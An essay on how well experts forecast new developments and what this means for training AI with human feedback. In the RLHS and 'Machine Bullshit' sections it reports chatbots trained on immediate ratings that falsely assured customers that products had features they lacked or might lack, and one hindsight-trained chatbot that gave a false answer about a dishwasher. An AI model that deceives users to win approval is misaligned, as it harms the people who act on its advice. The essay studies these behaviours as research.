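Five of these judgments held and six failed, but they are not a random sample. Researchers and journalists wrote about the seven cases because records had survived or the mistakes were interesting, and anyone who picks fifteen judgments from those cases already knows how they turned out. For example, Stoll, an astronomer, would look like a good judge of the internet if his forecast about books were replaced with his correct one about online harassment.

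A pattern noticed afterwards can also be a coincidence. If a researcher tests nine useless predictors of accuracy, each with an independent 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Fifteen judgments are too few to establish an explanation, though they can illustrate one, so most of the evidence has to come from larger studies of forecasting.

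### The kind of claim

In 1976, Wise checked American predictions from 1890 to 1940 and found that people had predicted technologies better than they had predicted the effects of those technologies. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a tendency to predict radical change does not by itself explain the failures.

One likely reason is that an effect depends on several things happening. Suppose a technology has a 70% chance of working, people have a 70% chance of adopting it if it works, and adoption has a 70% chance of producing the predicted effect. The effect then has only a 34% chance, although each step is likely. People often miss this. *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) describes forecasters who think a dam collapse causing mass drowning in California is more likely than mass drowning there from any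 cause, which is impossible because a dam collapse is one of the possible causes.

The AI cases fit Wise's finding. OpenAI was right that language models would improve, while Schmidt was wrong about AI's effect on elections. But Boese correctly predicted a social effect of the internet, and Morozov foresaw how governments would use social networks against their opponents. Forecasts of size were often badly wrong.

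A prediction can also be right about what will happen and wrong about when. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting its date. For example, Negroponte's forecast that online entertainment would overtake television came true about 25 years late.

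### A steady trend

The list of 100 innovations that Krugman discussed comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% met that standard.

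Albright then divided the list into nine fields, such as defence, materials and health. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were accurate, but no other field exceeded 50%. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

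Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to a steady trend. By 1967, computers had been getting more capable and cheaper for years. Lower costs let more people experiment and find new uses, which kept the trend going. This is plausible, but Albright proposed it after seeing which field had done well, and the computing forecasts may simply have been easier. Large companies already used computers in 1967, whereas nobody knew how to make a human hibernate. As Muehlhauser points out, we also lack a 1960s poll of other experts on the same 100 items, which would show how obvious each forecast seemed at the time.

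Other studies offer some support. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) analysed 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Those based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and forecasts of the economy did worst.

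The charity Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins's study but was not convinced by its results. Its paper *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* criticizes Mullins for treating every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, forecasters described the antennas that American deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins counted this as an error of 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

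Extending a trend also fails when the trend stops. Luu, who scored the predictions of well-known futurists, says Alvin Toffler often declared a trend important just as it was about to end. In *What we got wrong*, a review of its own failed forecasts, the European research institute EUISS lists extending current issues into the future as the first pattern in its mistakes.

A forecaster needs a reason to think that a trend will last. COVID-19 cases doubled every few days in March 2020, but that growth had to end because people would either change their behaviour or become immune. By contrast, the falling price of computing encouraged investment that lowered the price further.

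### Expertise

The largest test of whether expertise helps is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over two decades, he collected forecasts from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003, he had 82,361 forecasts (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*).

Most questions offered three outcomes. In an example from Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a participant might divide ten points among economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Each answer thus contained three probabilities, which is probably why *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) counts only about 28,000 predictions.

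Participants answered questions about countries inside and outside their fields, so Tetlock could compare specialists with outsiders. He measured their calibration and their discrimination, which is how well their probabilities separated the events that happened from those that did not. The figures below are converted from scores that Open Philanthropy took from the book.

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
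|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
| Outsiders, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Specialists, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| Outsiders, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

Specialists had almost no advantage. Years of experience and access to classified information made no significant difference either, according to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on the book. The best human forecasters predicted about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the best statistical models, which projected past values forward, predicted 47%.

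The average expert in these results did slightly better than random guessing, so the summary people often give, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, goes too far. The "outsiders" were also experts in other subjects. Caplan notes in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that when Tetlock gave questions to psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, they did far worse than the experts and worse than chance.

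Caplan, an economist, also argues that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. His *Tackling Tetlock* points out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions experts would find dumb, which removed the subjects on which experts agree and are usually right. Tetlock also divided the possible answers into sensible categories, without which a random guesser asked for a growth rate might have said 40%.

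Both objections are fair, but they mostly concern the comparison with chance. If Tetlock had asked whether France would still hold elections in two years, experts would easily have beaten a coin toss, but so would anybody who reads a newspaper. The experts' answers would not have shown whether a specialist on France can predict its future better than a specialist on Japan can.

Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, makes a different objection, which is that Tetlock chose people for their knowledge of facts about a country or subject. He would expect better forecasts from people who know how negotiation and strategy work in general. His game-theory models use facts from area specialists to calculate what political leaders will do, and he cites hundreds of published forecasts as evidence for them. Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound that the models must beat the average forecast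 of the specialists who supply the facts, because such an average is often more accurate than 80% or more of the people whose forecasts it combines.

Expertise did help on one subject in a small follow-up. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups had estimated the chance that various countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group had also estimated the chance that various borders would change.

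On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average squared error of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others. On borders they had no advantage, with an error of 0.097 compared with 0.092. Specialists may have done better on nuclear weapons because a nuclear programme takes years and leaves evidence they can interpret. But only three countries on the list changed their nuclear status, so luck could explain much of the result. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out.

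The other evidence on subject expertise is mixed. Wise found that expertise in a technology was unrelated to accuracy. In Luu's review, the more accurate futurists tended to have deep knowledge of their subject. In the social scientists' tournaments, publications on a topic helped very slightly. Knowing about forecasting as well as the subject may help. Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) describes a project with 217 questions about infectious disease, in which experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best.

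### Thinking style and fame

Tetlock found a clearer difference when he looked at how people reasoned. He borrowed his labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had quoted an ancient Greek line that a fox knows many things and a hedgehog knows one big thing. Tetlock's hedgehogs applied one favourite theory to many subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible. His foxes drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more. Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" and foxes to say "however".

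*Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports a combined accuracy score on which random guessing earns −0.01 and the average expert earns 0. Foxes scored 0.015, better than hedgehogs at −0.025 but far behind the best statistical models at 0.07. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them, perhaps because knowing more facts gave them more ways to defend a favourite theory.

Foxes had weaknesses too. When Tetlock asked participants to work through a range of scenarios before forecasting, foxes took unlikely scenarios too seriously and their scores fell, while hedgehogs dismissed those that did not fit their theories and their scores stayed the same. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong, Tetlock could also get more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

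Tschoegl and Armstrong think hedgehogs are still useful, because they show how far the outcome could plausibly be from the consensus. Tschoegl, who once forecast the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, suggests consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one. The average of the six gives a forecast, and their spread gives an idea of the risk. Hedgehogs also make more of the rare, spectacular predictions that come true, but they raise many more false alarms, which any assessment of their successes should include.

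Fame predicts a pundit's accuracy less well than some accounts claim. Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong* calls it the best predictor, with the most famous pundits doing worst, but *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes the same correlation as mild and not statistically significant. The correlation may also arise because television producers prefer guests with bold and simple opinions, rather than because fame makes forecasts worse.

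### Willingness to update

A few years after the book, Tetlock and his colleagues entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. In their Good Judgment Project, thousands of volunteers forecast world events and could revise their answers as news came in. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters spent more time deliberating and updating. They also tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics.

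These correlations don't show that updating itself improves judgment. Someone who revises a forecast the day before an election has seen more polls than someone who made a forecast in the spring and never updated it. A fair test would compare forecasts made on the same day with the same information. In the social scientists' tournaments, which came close to this, returning teams' revised forecasts were no more accurate than those of new teams.

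Forecasters who can update don't always do so fast enough. American intelligence agencies began warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in early December 2021. According to the Institute for Progress, users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not put the chance above 50% until mid-February. On February 18, days before Russian troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv, forecasters gave the troops only a 15% chance of entering the city.

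Changing one's mind also doesn't guarantee reaching the right answer. Andersen went within weeks from suspecting a laboratory escape to calling all such explanations implausible, and nobody yet knows whether his later view is closer to the truth.

### A view from another discipline

The dispute over airborne COVID-19 is the best example of outsiders correcting specialists. Morawska's group included physicists and engineers, who knew how particles move through air. Scientific American's *Expert Opinion Can’t Be Trusted if You Consult the Wrong Sort of Expert* gives another example, a ranking of 195 countries by pandemic readiness that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in October 2019. The United States ranked first, Britain second, New Zealand 35th and Vietnam 50th, but New Zealand and Vietnam had far lower death rates than the other two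 in the first year of COVID-19.

In the article, a historian of science blames the choice of experts. The panel was full of health officials and had no professional political scientist, psychologist, geographer or historian, so it overlooked the effects of politics and culture. This explanation sounds right, but the historian was writing after the event. Social scientists who predicted the pandemic's effects on American society were no more accurate than laypeople, so adding a few to the panel might not have changed the ranking.

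Outsiders also make bad predictions, but people tend to forget them unless the outsider is famous. Krugman applied economic reasoning to the internet and Stoll applied a scientist's scepticism, but both underestimated its growth. An outsider probably has the best chance of being right when the answer depends on a fact from their own field. For example, physics determines whether a 50-micrometre particle stays in the air, whereas how quickly people will join a network depends only partly on economics.

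### Pooling and stated confidence

The average of a group's forecasts is reliably more accurate than the average member's forecast, as the pandemic surveys showed, but it can still be far off. The British experts' median forecast of deaths was less than half the true figure. Tschoegl and Armstrong warn that unstructured group discussion makes experts more confident but not more accurate.

The way forecasts are averaged can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are. A newspaper reported that the best amateurs in the intelligence agencies' tournament had beaten professional analysts by 30%. The Institute for Progress traced the claim to an unpublished study that had used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than to combine the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' lead was 10% and not statistically significant.

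Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that his main finding was how overconfident political experts were. Kahn and Wiener may have been more overconfident still. They listed 100 innovations as very likely and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of those estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive by 2000, they were right about only half that many.

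Kahn and Wiener might instead have meant that most items had a good chance, say 65–90%, but they would still have been overconfident. Muehlhauser thinks this reading is less probable because of a second list in the same book. Kahn and Wiener called its 25 items "less likely" and put their odds between five to one against and five to one in favour. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they presumably gave the items on the main list an even higher one.

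Vague judgments are hard to prove wrong, so they last longer whatever their quality. Cautious statements that lasted were therefore not necessarily more accurate. Vague wording can also mislead. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The person who wrote that phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, according to a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes.

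A numerical probability prevents such misunderstandings and lets others measure calibration, but it alone is not evidence of good judgment. The American disease modellers gave a 45% chance to a disaster that happened, and the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's success at the Mathematical Olympiad.

### Time horizon

In the follow-up study by Tetlock and colleagues, average errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts were made. They grew about 2.5 times as fast for forecasts about borders as for those about nuclear weapons.

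Part of this growth arises because "no change" is an easier prediction over a short period, when little has had time to happen. Only 1 of the 42 nuclear questions had ended in a change after five years, but 5 had after 25 years. Even a forecaster who knew these rates in advance and gave every country the same probability would have had an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of questions that ended in a change. That comes to 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25. A larger error at 25 years therefore does not necessarily mean less skill.

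Forecasters also have to allow for the way that risks accumulate. If an event has a constant chance *f* in each period, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 10% risk every five years becomes a 41% risk over 25 years. People tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and someone who still says 10% for 25 years will look worse at long forecasts even if their five-year estimate was right.

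Other results on forecast length are less clear. In Tetlock's original study, accuracy fell only slightly between forecasts of one or two years and those of three to five. In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance a year before a question closed, while superforecasters were roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of 10 years, 11–20 years and more than 20 years. But she allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. This may have hidden a decline in accuracy.

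The early judgments in the seven cases show no simple link between accuracy and how far ahead they were made either. Cerf's forecast of American internet users, made about eight years ahead, was accurate, while disease modellers' forecasts of the next week's COVID-19 cases were off by half. How fast the situation is changing seems to matter as much as how far ahead the forecast is made.

### A stake in the earlier position

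People and institutions may defend a judgment because admitting a mistake would hurt them. The WHO took 21 months to state clearly that COVID-19 was airborne, after telling the public in capital letters that it was not. Gardner and Tetlock argue that famous commentators have little to gain from a fair contest, because even a good score is unlikely to match what their admirers expect. The Institute for Progress suggests that professional obligations or the risk to their reputation also sometimes keep experts from stating their real opinion.

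Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters as a whole overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists in nuclear weapons did so less than the others. They had expected the specialists to overestimate it more, because their field would seem more important if many countries were about to build a bomb. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the claim that larger language models would work better, and the claim was true.

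Having a stake may therefore do more to delay the correction of a mistake than to cause the mistake. Even this is hard to establish from past cases, because almost every institution has some stake in its earlier statements, and historians are more likely to look for that stake when the institution turned out to be wrong.

### How to test the predictors in advance

A better study would fix its sample before anyone knew the outcomes. The rule for choosing events could be to include every outbreak of an unidentified disease that the WHO announces and every new AI model that passes some threshold on a named test. For each event, the researchers would draw statements at random from news reports, official documents and scientific papers from the first month. They would also ask a fixed panel of specialists, experienced forecasters and laypeople to estimate probabilities for the same questions.

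Coders would record the nine features immediately, including the kind of claim, the speaker's field and any stake in an earlier position. Once the outcome was known, hindsight bias could affect whether they saw a trend as steady or an institution as stubborn. On dates set in advance, other judges would decide whether each statement had come true, without knowing who had made it. At least two judges should score every statement so that the organisers can measure how often they disagree. The organisers would also compare the forecasts with simple rules, such as predicting no change or extending the latest trend.

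Such a study would need to be large. Suppose 50% of judgments without some feature prove right, compared with 65% of judgments with it. Researchers would need about 330 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. But judgments of the same event tend to be right or wrong together, so the study would need more judgments if the feature is one that all judgments of an event share, such as a steady trend. If it collects 20 judgments per event and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the number required rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, to about 1,600 judgments of 80 events.

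Even then, the study would find only correlations. To learn what improves judgment, the organisers would have to assign some conditions at random. They could train half the panel in probability, show half their past errors, or have some work in teams and others alone. They cannot randomly assign expertise in virology or a reputation to protect, so it would remain uncertain whether those features affect judgment.

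Gardner and Tetlock add that the rival camps should agree beforehand on what evidence would prove them wrong, and that a neutral body should do the scoring. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing schools of thought make public bets on the results. The main obstacle is how long such tests take. A study of six-month forecasts could produce results within a few years, but a test of 25-year forecasts started now would not finish until the 2050s.

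## What this implies for human feedback on new AI situations

Companies release new AI models every few months, so they can't wait decades to learn which judgments were right. They train these models partly on human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers. Many of these ratings are early judgments, because the rater has to guess what will happen to someone who acts on the answer.

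### How ratings train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose standard steps Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. Developers begin by training a language model to follow instructions. Raters then see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the most common formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

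*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that its answers score higher, without moving it too far from its starting point.

The reward model generalises from the raters' choices to requests they never saw. This means people need to rate fewer responses, but it also spreads any mistake the raters share. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists raters' ability to recognise good performance among the method's strong assumptions.

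Raters can often do that on the spot, for instance by checking a sum. Advice is harder to rate. Suppose that in late March 2020 a teacher had asked a chatbot how to make a classroom safer, and a rater had to choose between an answer about opening windows and one about disinfecting desks. The WHO had just announced that COVID-19 was not airborne, so a conscientious rater might well have chosen the answer about desks. The reward model would then have learned to give ventilation advice lower scores in similar conversations. If only the choice was recorded, without the rater's reasons or confidence, nobody could have measured the rater's calibration.

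Even in familiar situations, a rater who sees only one conversation may reward the wrong thing. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, argues that such ratings favour agreement and reassurance over longer-term outcomes, which companies rarely measure.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), in which raters see the consequences of an answer before they judge it. A program simulates these consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and could expose people to harm.

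The proposal starts from the user's utility, which adds up how well things go for the user after the conversation and gives later results less weight:

*U* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … + *γ*^*N* *r*_*N*

Here *r* is the benefit or harm at each step, *γ* is a number between 0 and 1, and *N* is how many steps ahead the calculation goes.

The foresight value of a chatbot's answer is the utility a person expects, given what they believe after the conversation. Its hindsight value is the expected utility computed by a world model, a program that simulates what happens next. The world model's assumptions about the facts must not depend on what the chatbot said. A chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value by giving better advice or by making the person too optimistic, but false optimism does not raise the hindsight value.

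In one example from *RLHS*, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. Television A costs $1,807 and B costs $1,475, and both can play them. C costs $953, and its description does not specify whether it can. The chatbot can read the descriptions, but the customer sees only the prices. After training on immediate feedback, the chatbot claimed that all three could play 3D films, and the customer chose C. After training with hindsight, it said that C's description did not specify whether it could play them and that B was the cheaper of the other two, and the customer chose B.

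Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Buying nothing scores 0. For illustration, suppose C has a 50% chance of playing 3D films. If C can play them, buying B scores 953/1,475, or 0.65, because the customer overpaid. If C can't, buying B scores 1.

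| | False answer, customer buys C | Truthful answer, customer buys B |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight value | 1 | 0.82 |
| Hindsight value | 0 | 0.82 |

A customer who believes the false answer expects a perfect purchase, so the lie scores higher than the truth in immediate feedback but lower in hindsight. On this scoring, buying C would be the better gamble only if it had more than an 85% chance of playing 3D films.

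### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and used another 1,200 scenarios for testing.

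In each comparison, the simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and judged which store gave better service. Under immediate feedback, it made this judgment right after the conversations. Under "partial hindsight", it first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product it bought met its requirement.

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7b. One training method used a reward model, and the other adjusted the language model directly from the comparisons. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

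| Feedback | Training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | With reward model | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | With reward model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate | Direct | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | Direct | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, its customers were almost perfectly satisfied, even though they would have been better off buying nothing. Training it on feedback given in hindsight made the average purchase barely worthwhile.

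The training also affected tasks unrelated to shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise made-up information, Llama-3-8b scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested the Llama-3-8b chatbots on 200 Americans. Each participant received one shopping task, questioned one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

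| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of each conversation would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

These people judged finished chatbots, whereas all the feedback used in training came from a language model. To check whether the model could stand in for people, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten comparisons, and the model agreed with the majority every time. Ten is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority on only 80% of comparisons would still have about an 11% chance of matching it on all ten.

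Partial hindsight also left room for deception. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said the $950 one was the only suitable option. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, but couldn't tell from this that a cheaper one had them too. Liang and colleagues describe the chatbot as withholding information, although its answer was false.

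The larger doubt is whether simulation works in unfamiliar situations. A good simulation in these experiments mostly required using the description that came with each product, but nobody had such a description of COVID-19 in March 2020.

### Work since then

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group looked more closely at how immediate feedback had changed its models. The researchers gave Llama-3-8b shopping scenarios in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. When the product lacked the feature, the model claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before training on immediate feedback and 67.9% afterward. When the information was missing, it did so 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterward.

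They also measured the probability the model gave each claim in a multiple-choice question. These estimates changed less than the claims did, so the model seems mainly to have become less likely to report its estimates. Training multiplied the odds of a false assurance by about 16 when the feature was absent and by about 21 when the information was missing. Missing information is closer to a new situation, so this result is worrying, though it comes from one kind of task and one small model.

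Other researchers have studied delayed consequences without testing RLHS. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes AI agents that run simulated businesses. The researchers return a business to a saved morning and let the agent continue four times. Each continuation has the same history and future chance events as an earlier reference run, so a difference in profit reflects the agent's decisions rather than luck.

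The method can still teach the agent nothing if success is too rare. With basic instructions, one model beat the reference run 8.3% of the time. If the four attempts in a group were independent, all four would fail about 71% of the time, and a score that records only success or failure would then give the training algorithm nothing to compare. With extra formulas and business advice in its instructions, the agent succeeded 37.5% of the time, which would reduce the share of groups in which every attempt fails to about 15%.

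### The forecaster behind the simulation

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulation can still be useful because its errors do not depend on what the chatbot says, and so do not reward it for misleading anyone. They tested this by simulating the outcomes with the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7b, instead of the model ten times its size. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

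This addresses the worry about persuasion but not the worry about mistakes. If a simulator built in March 2020 had assumed that only droplets spread COVID-19, opening a window would have made no difference in any simulated classroom. The chatbot's persuasiveness could not have changed that assumption, but training would still have favoured the advice about desks. The rater would also have been more confident in the mistake after seeing what appeared to be the result.

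AI systems have become much better forecasters since the RLHS experiments. Metaculus, the forecasting site, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it). A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and 0 means the teams did equally well.

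| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference in the summer was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, found in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its own test. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he revised that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

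Adding more bots to the team did not help. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in the summer, compared with −0.26 for a team of the top ten. A developer who wants several models to simulate consequences should therefore first check how well each one forecasts.

Metaculus scores its bots on questions that get definite answers within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A simulator for human feedback has to predict what a particular person will do with an AI's answer and how that will turn out. A bot that scores well on Metaculus may still do this poorly, and even professional forecasters have underestimated unprecedented events.

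Developers can test that skill directly by comparing simulations with what real people did. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a system that starts with a real conversation and a written description of the user. Several models simulate the user from the description, a judge program lists where the simulated behaviour differs from the real user's, and another model revises the description. This tests whether simulations match how people talk to a chatbot, but does not yet test predictions of what happens to them afterwards.

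### Luck and long delays

Outcome bias may lead raters who see outcomes to blame sound advice for bad luck. Suppose one recommendation works 70% of the time and another works 60% of the time, and a rater sees one simulated outcome of each. When exactly one works, it will be the worse recommendation 39% of the time. Over thousands of comparisons, the better one still wins more often, so ordinary luck mostly adds noise. Rare disasters are a bigger problem because a harm that follows one answer in a thousand will be missing from most small samples, and raters who do see it may react so strongly that the model learns to avoid reasonable risks.

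A simulator can replay the same decision many times, which real life doesn't allow. The rater could see that 92 of 100 simulated patients survived an operation, instead of seeing only one story in which the patient died. The rater could also give one rating for the outcome and another for whether the information available to the model justified its answer.

Some consequences take years to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation after *N* steps does little harm if *N* is large enough. How large it must be depends on how much weight the future gets. If each step counts for *γ* times as much as the one before, the steps left out carry *γ*^(*N* + 1) of the total weight. A simulation that runs 12 months ahead leaves out about 25% of the total if each month counts for 90% as much as the month before, and 88% if each counts for 99% as much. The proof does not address whether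 the simulation is accurate.

Real evidence may arrive too late to help. The study of how Facebook's arrival affected American students' mental health appeared in 2022, about 16 years after the site finished opening to colleges. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) offers a compromise. Its method predicts several kinds of user behaviour at different times after an answer, and developers can choose which behaviours training should encourage or discourage. This brings in some later evidence, but it relies on the chosen behaviours being good signs of whether the user benefits.

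Time alone doesn't improve a judgment. The scientists who looked back on six months of the pandemic still misjudged that period. To judge better, a rater has to see the relevant consequences.

### Training on reasons

Developers can also give a model general reasons for behaving in certain ways, so that it depends less on somebody having rated a similar case. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains what values the company wants Claude to have and why. The document plays a central part in training, and Anthropic wants all its other guidance to be consistent with it.

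Askell and colleagues write that clear rules are more predictable than good judgment, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate into doing harm. But the people who write rules can't anticipate every situation, so the constitution relies mainly on judgment. It keeps a few firm rules, which it says make most sense where mistakes would have severe consequences. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Fortune (2026) that a model needs to apply broad principles to judge new situations well.

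Askell and colleagues also expect explained principles to carry over to new cases better than unexplained rules. They imagine training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotions, even when this doesn't help the user. Claude might then learn more broadly to put protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs. They describe this as their current understanding, and the example doesn't test it.

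A rater or an AI evaluator that compares two answers using a principle such as "care about the user's long-term well-being" still has to predict which answer will be better for the user in the long term. Principles can also rest on predictions. Claude's constitution gives human oversight priority over Claude's other values for now, because training is imperfect and people may need to correct a model whose values turn out to be harmful. That argument depends on how reliable training is, which may change.

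People can also keep applying a reason after the evidence no longer supports it. In 1910 Charles Chapin gave reasons for dismissing airborne infection, and health authorities were still applying them to a new virus in 2020. A mistaken principle can affect every case to which a model applies it, while a mistaken rating mainly affects similar cases. This is the most serious objection to training on reasons, and Askell and colleagues accept its premise, writing that parts of their thinking may look "deeply wrong in retrospect" and that they intend to revise the document.

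Written reasons are at least easier to correct than unexplained ratings. A developer who learns that a principle is mistaken can rewrite the paragraph that states it and train the next model on the new version. If the feedback were instead ten thousand choices between answers with no reasons given, the developer couldn't tell from them which ones depended on the mistake.

Anthropic may not notice its mistakes in time, since institutions tend to be slow to withdraw what they have said publicly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, would like the company to promise that it will always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes to Claude's constitution, and say so publicly if it overrules either (*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). He also points out that future models will train on text that includes the constitution and discussion of it, so they will know if Anthropic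 changes it. This makes silent changes harder, but future models will also keep learning from the reasons Anthropic has abandoned.

### Practices for rating new situations

The seven cases suggest several ways to improve human feedback on unprecedented situations. Experiments with AI systems support some of these ideas, while others rest on an analogy with human forecasters.

| Practice | Basis |
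|---|---|
| Show raters simulated consequences | Tested on AI systems, in three kinds of consumer advice |
| Choose simulators by their forecasting record | Partly tested, since selected teams of bots forecast better |
| Pool the judgments of several raters | Analogy with pandemic forecasts |
| Include raters from several fields | Analogy with the dispute over airborne infection |
| Record reasons and confidence | Analogy with forecasting tournaments |
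| Rate old answers again on fixed dates | Partly tested, over minutes rather than months |

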